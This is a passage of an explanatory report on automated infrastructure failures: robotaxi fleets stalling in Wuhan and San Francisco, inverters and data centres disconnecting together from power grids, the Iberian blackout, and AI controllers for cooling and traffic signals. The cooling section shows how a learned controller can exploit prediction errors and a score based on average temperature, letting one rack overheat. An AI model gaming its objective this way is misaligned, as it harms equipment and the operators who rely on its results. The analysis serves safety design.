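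### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

The cars in San Francisco could reach the staff but had to wait, whereas those in Wuhan may have lost their connection to the staff on the evening of 31 March 2026.

Police said numerous Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, apparently because of a system failure. They said passengers had got out safely, nobody was injured, and the cause was under investigation. The Standard reported that the figure of at least 100 cars came from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

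Chinese press accounts are more detailed. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days after the event, reports that 80 to 100 cars lost communication with their cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. The account is plausible, and a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) said customer service had blamed a network fault. But a customer service agent may have known little that evening, and in September Baidu had still not published the specific cause or what it had changed.

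Reports also conflict on whether there were crashes. 凤凰网科技 describes several rear-end collisions, and Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of Apollo Go cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. But Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports no accidents. The police statement ruled out injuries but not minor collisions, so the videos probably deserve more weight.

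Passengers who asked for help had very different experiences. One saw a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, waited ten, and then pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds and told him he could get out. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A shortage of agents could explain the difference, since the first callers would have got through quickly and the rest would have had to keep trying. Some passengers were reportedly stuck for nearly two hours.

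The ADS does the driving on board, so a car with working sensors and brakes could in principle carry on after losing its connection. But the company could no longer answer its requests for help, track its position or order it to stop, so a rule that makes the car stop early is a reasonable precaution when one modem breaks. If a hundred cars lose contact together, the same rule creates a hundred obstacles that nobody can direct. Some of the Apollo Go cars froze in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

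A better rule would probably have the car drive on to the first safe place to park, using only its onboard systems. The company would have to accept having no control over the car for a few minutes. China's draft national standard would require an automated driving system to do roughly this by itself when communications or remote assistance fail.

Apollo Go suspended all its rides in Wuhan on 1 April. The authorities then stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, which prevented every company from adding cars, starting trials or expanding to new cities. The freeze lasted until regulators finished a safety review in late June, and the authorities were gradually issuing permits again by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

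By 3 August, riders could reportedly call Apollo Go cars again, but only in three districts on the outskirts of Wuhan. In one of them, users waited a long time without getting a car, FintecDaily reports. One evening's failure had kept the service off the road for about four months and delayed competitors whose cars had not failed.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping is an attractive response to almost any problem because a stationary car cannot run anybody over. But other drivers can hit the stopped car, or hit each other while avoiding it.

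In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles passed it safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

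Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers were to blame for most of them. When the Waymo car made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious.

The danger of a stopped car depends on the speed of the traffic. At 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 120 metres to stop. At 13 metres per second, the same driver needs about 34 metres. A stop that is only a nuisance on a city street can be very dangerous just beyond a bend on a ring road, where drivers may not see the car in time to stop.

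The risk of a crash also depends on how long the cars stay stopped, so a slow rescue is itself a safety problem. Suppose that 1,500 vehicles an hour approach each stopped car, and that one driver in 100,000 crashes as a result. If 100 cars stop for two minutes each, 5,000 vehicles pass them, and there is about a 1 in 20 chance of a crash. If the cars stay for two hours, 300,000 vehicles pass them, and the expected number of crashes is three.

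Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 system, even though a robotaxi has nobody on board to take over. Such a standard would be hard to define for places like the ramp onto US 101, where every available stop was bad. But without one, a company can count a car stopped in the middle of a ring road as having reached its safe state.

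### What emergency crews can do

A firefighter who finds a driverless car in the way can call the company's hotline or speak to remote staff through the car. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo car to make it contact support, GSMinfo reports. If nobody answers, trained crews can try to take the car out of automated mode and move it themselves. According to Waymo (2024), the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's procedures for this and watched the cars respond to officers' instructions on a closed course. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person.

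These methods work better for one car than for dozens. Even outside emergencies, calls from San Francisco's traffic management centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024 and show no sign of getting shorter, according to *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Fast Company's findings. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, also says such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

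Obstruction grows much faster than the number of stuck cars. Suppose ten crews each need 20 minutes to clear a car. If ten cars are stuck, the crews clear them all in 20 minutes, and the total obstruction is 10 × 20 = 200 car-minutes. If 100 cars are stuck, the crews need ten rounds, and the last ten cars move after 200 minutes. The total is then 10 × 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 car-minutes, so ten times as many cars cause 55 times as much obstruction.

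San Francisco officials told the March hearing that removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on first responders for this. Koopman told Fast Company that robotaxis impose burdens on other road users that human drivers do not, and that people should recognise those burdens even if the benefits turn out to be larger. Waymo's crash record, which is good by the company's own estimates, does not measure these burdens.

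### What Waymo changed

Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had adjusted its driving software and given its hotline dispatchers more training, in addition to the new triage. It had already announced after the blackout that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

This last change addresses the source of the backlog, since a car with information about a blackout has less need to send remote staff a request about each dark signal. As the queue example shows, though, it must eliminate most requests to shorten the wait much. It also shifts responsibility from remote staff to the software at intersections where police may be directing traffic by hand, as they were during the blackout, so it is an improvement only if the software's decisions are good enough. The crash of May 2026, in which a Waymo car set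 off after an officer had told it to stop, shows how this can go wrong.

Later events had different triggers. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that the stranded cars also blocked traffic.

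On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there after several of its cars blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). One car stopped in the middle of a road and instructed its rider to stay inside. Earlier in the year, the company had recalled its fleet because a car drove into deep water. Stopping short of the water is much better for the passengers, but when many cars do it in the same storm, they also cause a traffic jam.

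The two events suggest that Waymo has been preparing for a repeat of the last emergency more than for emergencies in general, though neither shows that its changes for blackouts failed. In a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators would be derelict if they did not require proof that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage the phone network and block roads within the same minute, just as thousands of people needed an ambulance.

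Smith similarly asks for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and a public that has come to depend on driverless cars. He would involve local officials, who often know most about such problems and have the least power over them. He also wants Waymo to explain in detail what went wrong, what it still does not know, and when it has made each change. By that standard the hearing was disappointing, since Waymo would not even say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

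### Rules for emergencies, and the risk of a shared channel

California's main law on this subject, AB 1777, has applied to driverless cars since July 2026. A company must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and give each car a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. Officials can also send the company an emergency geofence, a boundary on a map around the scene of a fire or a shooting. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area or avoid it.

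The law addresses much of what went wrong in December 2025, when dispatchers who called the hotline were left on hold. But a hotline needs enough people to answer it, and a geofence cannot free a car that has already stopped inside the boundary, surrounded by traffic. Geofences also suit fixed places better than moving ones, so one would have been of little use when a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling road block, an incident described in Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In such a block, a California Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold the traffic behind it.

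Cities elsewhere may have less influence. In Texas, the state regulates driverless cars, so officials in Austin can do little more than pass residents' complaints on to the company, according to GSMinfo.

Geofences and fleet-wide pauses both need a channel that lets a few people command many cars, and that channel is also a security risk. An intruder who gained access to the channel might be able to stop a whole fleet, and a forged geofence could clear robotaxis out of a district or trap them at its edges. An employee's mistake could have the same effects.

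Companies can require proof of who sent a command, ask for a second person's approval before it goes to the whole fleet, and limit what remote commands can make a car do. Each of these protections has a drawback in an emergency. A second approval takes time when officials need the cars gone in two minutes, and a car that checks commands carefully may reject a genuine one. Cutting off remote commands altogether would close this route to attackers, but the company would then be unable to call its cars off the road in the next blackout.

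## How can automatic devices turn a small grid fault into a large one?

Automatic devices can turn a small grid fault into a large one by all reacting to it in the same way at once. A short circuit on a power line usually lasts less than a tenth of a second, because switches at the ends of the line disconnect it. But devices over a wide area measure the disturbance, and if they share a rule to switch off in response, the grid can lose as much power as a large power station produces. This is common-cause failure again, as in a fleet of cars that depends on one network, except that every device may be working as its designers intended.

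### Why supply and demand must match

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators have to supply as much power as customers use at every instant. If supply falls short, the heavy generators in conventional power stations, which all spin in step, make up the difference from the energy of their rotation. This slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency, while a surplus speeds them up and raises it.

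Before any governor has responded, the frequency changes at the rate

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency in hertz per second, f₀ the normal frequency, ΔP the gap between supply and demand in megawatts, and S the total rated power of the spinning generators. The inertia constant, H, is how many seconds the generators could supply their rated power from their rotational energy alone. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with S = 30,000 MW and H = 3 seconds suddenly loses 1,500 MW of supply. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,500/(2 × 3 × 30,000), or about 0.42 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop by 1 hertz in 2.4 seconds.

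The same loss on a grid ten times larger would change the frequency a tenth as fast. Solar panels and batteries have no rotating mass, so if they replaced half the spinning generators in this example, S would halve and the rate would double to 0.83 hertz per second.

Grid operators also have to keep the voltage within limits. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It drops near a short circuit and rises where demand suddenly disappears.

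### Why a device disconnects itself

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current of the grid. It continually measures the grid's voltage wave so that it can produce current in step with it. Its protection settings make it stop if the frequency or voltage stays outside a set range for longer than a set time. Data centres have similar settings, which make them switch to batteries or diesel generators.

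Such settings protect equipment, which abnormal voltage can damage, and repair workers, who could be electrocuted if a small solar plant kept running after the utility had cut off the local line. But settings that suit a small plant may be wrong for a large solar farm.

### Solar inverters misread the frequency

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on major power lines. Protection equipment cleared all of them normally, but large solar farms reduced their output after four of them. In the largest drop, at 11:45 a.m., the grid lost 1,178 MW, although none of the farms had lost its connection. The official account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's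 high-voltage grid.

NERC attributes about 700 MW of the loss to a false frequency reading. Two of a line's three conductors had short-circuited for about 42 milliseconds, which shifted and distorted the voltage wave. Software that calculates frequency from the wave's timing can mistake such a shift for a change in frequency. At 60 Hz, the normal frequency in the US, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and at 57 Hz it lasts 17.5. An inverter that timed a single cycle would read about 57 Hz if the fault delayed the wave by 0.9 milliseconds. Real inverters use a more elaborate method that has the same weakness.

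The settings made these inverters shut off within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

Another 450 MW or so of generation paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and it took about two minutes to return to full output. About 100 MW shut off because of excess current inside the inverters, which the manufacturers could not immediately explain.

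The 10-millisecond setting came partly from a misunderstanding. NERC's standard defined a range of frequencies in which plants had to stay connected, and its table listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies at or below 57 Hz. Manufacturers thought this required inverters to shut off, but NERC meant only to allow it. Many inverters also had to pass a certification based on rules for small generators on local networks, and those rules conflicted with NERC's standard.

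The problem extended beyond one product and one fire. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) gathered data from 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers. Once the local utility and grid operator knew what to look for, they found more cases, bringing the total to eleven by May 2017.

### Data centres switch to backup together

In Virginia, the grid lost demand rather than supply. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic controls try to reconnect a line after a fault because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, last only an instant. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the repeated short circuits caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each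 lasted at most 66 milliseconds but cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

In many data centre designs, batteries take over during a voltage dip and the site returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also had a rule that *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls "3 strikes you're out". After a certain number of dips within a certain time, typically three within a minute, the site moved to backup power and stayed there until somebody reconnected it by hand.

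At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Reconnecting a line restores power quickly after a brief fault, and counting dips protects computers from a grid that may be about to fail. If the line's controls had waited more than a minute after each round of attempts to reconnect, three dips would not have occurred within a minute, though customers might have waited longer for power after a brief fault. The grid's operators had not anticipated the loss.

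The consequences were mild. The frequency rose by only 0.047 Hz because the eastern US grid is so large. Local voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, devices that raise voltage.

A much larger repeat followed on 22 July 2026, after part of a conductor came loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. About 3,800 MW of demand transferred to backup power, the most that PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, had ever experienced. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. A first wave of 2,970 MW left during the attempts to reconnect the line. This pushed up the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage drove off another 1,099 MW. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the estimated total.)

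The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. The second wave is still worrying because those data centres were reacting to other data centres disconnecting rather than to the original fault. In principle, a chain like this can continue until little is left to disconnect. Something similar had already happened in Spain, where generators disconnected instead of data centres.

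### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the panel's conclusions, describes a chain of disconnections caused by high voltage, which had never before led to a blackout in Europe.

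The chain of events involved reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in each cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, while lightly loaded lines supply reactive power and raise it.

That morning, power and voltage on the grid had gone through episodes of oscillation. Operators damped the swings, but their measures reduced the power carried by some lines, which raised the voltage. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect.

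Several things that could have held the voltage down did too little. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

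At 12:32:57, a generator's transformer tripped in Granada, where 355 MW of generation was lost. The disconnected plants had been absorbing reactive power, which now stayed on the grid, and the voltage rose further. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and one second later 928 MW more disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

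Automatic equipment cut off customers to save the grid, as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of power and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further, because it reduced the load on the lines.

Who is to blame, and for how much, is still disputed. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, and the companies that own the power stations publicly blamed each other in 2025. The panel declined to assign liability, and its findings implicate nearly everyone. Many protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, which reflects badly on plant owners. The manual reactors belonged to the grid operator, while rule-makers were responsible for the high voltage limit and the lack of a penalty. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reported that the panel had struggled to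 get good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, which will not help settle the question.

The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, but the government and some experts rejected the claim that these had left the grid vulnerable. The panel's evidence partly supports both sides. Wind and solar plants were not regulating the voltage, but the panel considers the solutions already technically feasible, so the way the plants were run seems more at fault than the technology.

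### Sensible rules, copied many times

The devices that disconnected in these events followed fixed thresholds, timers and counts, without AI, so the events provide little evidence about learned controllers. They do show how a rule that works well for one owner can do harm when many owners use it.

For the owner of a single data centre, the transfer to backup power in Virginia was a success because the computers kept running. The data centre's own event log does not show the trouble on the grid as a problem (POWER Magazine, 2026). On the 30,000 MW grid in the formula example, one 60 MW data centre disconnecting would change the frequency at 0.017 hertz per second, which hardly matters. If 50 such sites disconnected together, the rate would be 0.83 hertz per second, twice that of the original example.

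Tests of single devices can still find part of the problem. After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers played recordings of the fault back into their inverters, and one model again calculated a frequency far too low. Someone could have run that test earlier if they had thought to use such a distorted wave. But it would not have shown how many inverters would shut off together, which depends on what other owners have installed, their settings and where the next fault occurs. In Spain, and in the second wave in Virginia, the voltage at each device also depended on what other devices had just done, which a test bench with a steady power supply cannot reproduce.

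### Many devices, one price

A shared price can have the same effect as a shared fault. Home batteries, car chargers and thermostats can respond automatically to the price of electricity. This helps the grid if they use less when power is scarce, but they may all respond at once.

Suppose a small city's electricity demand peaks at 120 MW in the evening and is 40 MW after midnight, when a cheap rate begins that lasts until 6 a.m. The city has 20,000 electric cars, each of which needs two hours of charging at 7 kW. If every charger starts at midnight, the cars draw 140 MW and total demand jumps to 180 MW, which is 60 MW higher than the evening peak the cheap rate was meant to relieve.

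Randomised delays are a simple remedy, but their length matters. Since 2022, rules in Great Britain have required most new home chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes. In the example, this would spread the jump over ten minutes and give power stations time to respond, but demand would still peak at 180 MW because each car charges for much longer than that. If the start times were spread evenly over four hours, at most half the cars would charge at once, and demand would peak at 110 MW. A schedule that kept charging level all night would lower the peak further, to about 87 MW, but somebody would have to coordinate the chargers, and a mistake in the schedule would affect every car.

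Batteries can cause larger swings because they can both draw power and supply it. If 1,000 MW of batteries switch from charging to discharging when the price rises above a threshold, the balance of the grid shifts by 2,000 MW. If the extra supply then brings the price back below the threshold, they may all switch back.

Thermostats that respond to electricity prices tend to cause trouble after a high price ends. Suppose 90,000 air conditioners of 3 kilowatts each run a third of the time, at different moments, drawing 90 MW on average. If they all switch off for an hour because the price is high, every home gets warm. When the price falls, they all start together and draw 270 MW. A short random delay before restarting helps little, because every home needs a long spell of cooling.

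### Requirements to stay connected

The main remedy for mass disconnection is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a device to stay connected, or return quickly, during disturbances of a stated depth and length. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out PJM's proposal for data centres. A site could draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Its computers could run on batteries in the meantime, so the owner would not have to accept an outage.

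Most of the loss in July 2024 came from devices that counted repeated dips, so a rule about single dips would not necessarily have prevented it. Dominion now requires large data centres to ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is close to what happened that evening.

How the rules treat existing sites may matter more than the exact limits. Texas has approved similar requirements, but they exempt sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) is stricter. It gives sites already under way until 1 November 2027 to comply, or a year after they open if that is later, and allows PJM to demand faster changes from a site that endangers the grid.

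National rules are further behind. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centres and cryptocurrency mines by the end of the year. The proposed rules passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But NERC's first standards mainly cover connection procedures and data for models, and Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements only in 2027.

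*Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) describes a draft exception to the ride-through standard for inverters. Certain plants with direct-current links would not have to ride through repeated dips within ten seconds, because the parts that absorb the surplus energy can withstand only a limited amount of heat.

### Evidence for the remedies

The fix for the false frequency readings of 2016 is convincing because the manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before shutting off for low frequency, and the fault had distorted the wave for only a few hundredths of a second. The low-voltage pauses were harder to fix. NERC's simulations suggested that a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to low voltage. At least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when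 voltage dips.

Further losses followed. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers a loss during another California wildfire in October 2017, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* covers a widespread loss of solar power in Utah in April 2023. PJM had adopted ride-through guidelines for inverters in 2019, but they were voluntary. This record suggests that advice and voluntary guidelines work poorly. It is much weaker evidence about binding rules, and the binding rules for data centres are too new to have a record.

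Ride-through may also be harder to achieve when a fault involves more than one of a line's conductors. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2026), which covers losses of demand at cryptocurrency mines, warns that enhancements are unlikely to solve the problem in such faults. The worst Blue Cut fault and the Virginia fault of July 2026 were both of this kind.

Better computer models could at least help operators estimate how much demand might drop off the grid at once. In January 2025, NERC recommended that grid companies require such models from large customers and study the possible losses. Eighteen months later, 3,800 MW still dropped off PJM's grid without warning. The models also need accurate settings. A model that included a data centre's batteries but omitted the rule that counts dips would predict that the site returns almost at once, when it might stay off the grid for hours. The owner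 can also change those settings after the study, so grid operators need to know about changes and check the model against what the site does in real faults.

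## How far is AI trusted to run infrastructure by itself?

AI in infrastructure seems mostly to give advice, which people are free to ignore. Where it acts by itself, operators keep it within limits that it cannot change. The best-documented examples are cooling plants, where problems usually take minutes to develop and ordinary controls can take over.

### Four grades of authority

Infrastructure software can have four levels of authority. At the first, it recommends actions and an operator decides whether to carry them out. At the second, it prepares an action that takes effect once somebody approves it. At the third, it acts by itself within hard limits enforced by other equipment or software. At the fourth, it would control the pump or switch directly, without approval or enforced limits. No publicly documented infrastructure system seems to have this fourth level of authority.

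In July 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing a pilot at the lowest grade. Its engineers read hundreds of reports about out-of-service equipment. According to Hindustan Times' *One US state is using AI to fight power cuts*, software called Genie would scan the reports and write summaries for operators to review. If the summaries proved reliable, CAISO might later automate more of its work, such as forecasting renewable output. The software would not switch any equipment, so its role would be much smaller than the headline suggests.

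AI can do harm even when it only gives advice. If a summary fails to mention that a line is down for repair, an operator may plan as if the line were available. Checking every summary against the original reports would catch this, but it would use up most of the time the software saves.

Human approval works better for rare decisions, such as a new timetable for a traffic signal, than for frequent ones. A controller that adjusts a plant every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and someone who has approved the last 287 without finding a fault probably won't examine the next one closely.

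### Cooling a data centre

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a data centre removes with chillers, pumps and fans. The best setting for each cooling machine depends on the others and on the weather, so engineers cannot test every combination. This makes cooling an attractive job for a controller trained by machine learning.

In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre from a controller trained by offline reinforcement learning, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring the results of its actions. The offline version learns from records of past operation, so it needs no risky experiments on the equipment.

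Google did the best-known early work with DeepMind, its AI subsidiary. From 2016, their software recommended cooling settings for data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. This cut cooling energy by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But staff found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the software could do it for them.

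*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the controller that followed. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded any combination that broke a safety constraint or whose prediction was too uncertain. From those that remained, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It checked that choice against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's control system then checked it against its own limits before carrying it out.

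Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules would take over. If the controller broke a safety constraint, the plant automatically moved to a neutral state, gradually to avoid sudden changes.

Google reported average savings of about 30% from direct control, less than it had claimed for the recommendations. The company had limited the controller to a narrower range of settings for safety, which may explain part of the difference. The 30% refers to the energy used per unit of cooling. If cooling used a tenth of a site's electricity (an illustrative figure), the whole site would save 3%.

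These are the company's own figures, and they compare the controller with past performance, so milder weather or newer equipment could explain some of the improvement. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the earlier 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

Later trials found smaller energy savings, but the evidence for them is more convincing. DeepMind and Google tested reinforcement learning at two commercial sites with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The trials compared the learned controller with an alternative during live operation, so changes in weather or equipment are less likely to explain the result. But *A Survey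 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that two experiments are not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have predicted the effects of each option and picked the best.

### How a learned controller can overheat a room

A hard limit on a controller's commands does not guarantee a limit on their consequences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the designers in the Trane trials could guarantee that the controller never sent a forbidden setting, but could only predict whether a future sensor reading would stay within bounds.

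Those predictions are least reliable in conditions absent from the training data. Google's training set grew to more than 80 million examples by July 2018, but examples recorded minutes apart are often nearly identical. A site that records its state every five minutes collects about 105,000 snapshots a year, but they may include only one severe heatwave. If the next heatwave is hotter, the network will still produce a prediction, which may look no different from a good one.

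Errors in a simulator or predictive model cause more trouble than their average size suggests, because the controller searches for the settings that use the least energy. Suppose the temperature limit is 27°C and 1,000 combinations of settings would each heat the room to 28°C. If the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, it will predict temperatures below 27°C for about 23 of these combinations (2.3%), making them look safe. The controller will tend to pick one of them because they involve less cooling than the safe combinations and so use less energy.

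If the controller had to keep the predicted temperature at least one degree below the limit, the expected number of unsafe combinations that look safe would fall from 23 to about 0.03. This margin would increase energy use, because the controller would also reject many safe combinations. Google's rule of discarding uncertain predictions has a similar purpose, but it works only if the software correctly identifies which predictions are uncertain.

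The score used in training can also omit something important. Suppose it rewards low energy use as long as the average temperature stays under 27°C. If 99 racks of computers are at 24°C and one is at 40°C, the average is 24.2°C, so the controller gets the full score while that rack overheats. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that, to address this problem, one group of researchers replaced the assumption of a uniform temperature with a measure for each rack.

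Even a score that penalises overheating may not prevent it, because a large enough energy saving can outweigh the penalty. Another approach corrects unsafe actions before they reach the plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* summarises research in which a controller first learned to imitate existing operation and then had its actions corrected in this way. This controller broke temperature limits much less often than one trained with penalties, and still saved a substantial amount of power.

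Faulty sensors can defeat several protections at once. If a sensor reads 3 degrees too low, the controller will cool too little, and a second check that uses the same sensor will approve the mistake. A separate thermometer connected to a simple cut-off would protect the computers better than another layer of software. (Runtime monitors, which override unsafe actions during operation, are also only as good as their sensors.)

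Learning on the live plant adds another risk, because the controller has to try unfamiliar actions to discover their effects. According to *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), the danger is highest early on, and such concerns hinder the use of reinforcement learning in real data centres. Its proposed method uses an established rule-based controller as a reference, so that the learner must meet its safety constraints at every step, not just on average.

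### Traffic signals

Traffic signals have unusually strict limits on what their controller can do. In the US, the roadside cabinet normally contains a separate device that switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting directions get a green at once. Engineers also fix minimum crossing times for pedestrians. A poor controller can therefore cause long queues, and perhaps delay an ambulance, but it should not be able to send two streams of traffic into each other.

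Surtrac, a traffic-signal system developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and first installed in Pittsburgh, acts by itself within limits like these. It uses detectors to estimate when vehicles will reach a junction, then schedules the green times and updates the schedule every few seconds. Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Surtrac adapts to traffic using an optimisation method that people wrote, not one learned through training.

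Google's Green Light recommends changes to traffic-light timing in cities on several continents, but city engineers decide whether to make them. It uses driving data from Google Maps to find junctions where different timing might reduce stops. Engineers can reject a bad recommendation, or restore the old timing if they have already made the change.

Researchers have published many studies of reinforcement learning for traffic signals, but most of the results come from simulators. A simulated controller may receive an exact count of every car, while real detectors miss some cars and can fail altogether. Simulated drivers also don't double-park or block junctions unless programmed to.

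The choice of comparison can also make a learned controller look better than it is. Suppose it cuts delays by 25% compared with a fixed timetable, but an ordinary adaptive system would cut them by 20%. For every 100 minutes of delay under the fixed timetable, the learned controller leaves 75 and the adaptive system leaves 80. A city that already has adaptive signals would therefore cut its delays by only about 6% by switching to the learned controller.

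### Two junctions that lengthen each other's queues

Controllers that work well separately can still interfere with each other. Suppose junctions A and B are 150 metres apart on a busy two-way road, with 10 cars waiting at each on average. Each controller's score depends only on its own queue. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

A longer green light for the main road at junction A shortens the queue there by 4 cars. But it also releases a batch of cars that reaches junction B during a red light and backs up across a side street, adding 6 cars to the queue at B. Because traffic runs both ways, a longer green at B lengthens the queue at A in the same way.

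| | B keeps its normal green | B uses a longer green |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its normal green | 10 cars at A, 10 at B | 16 at A, 6 at B |
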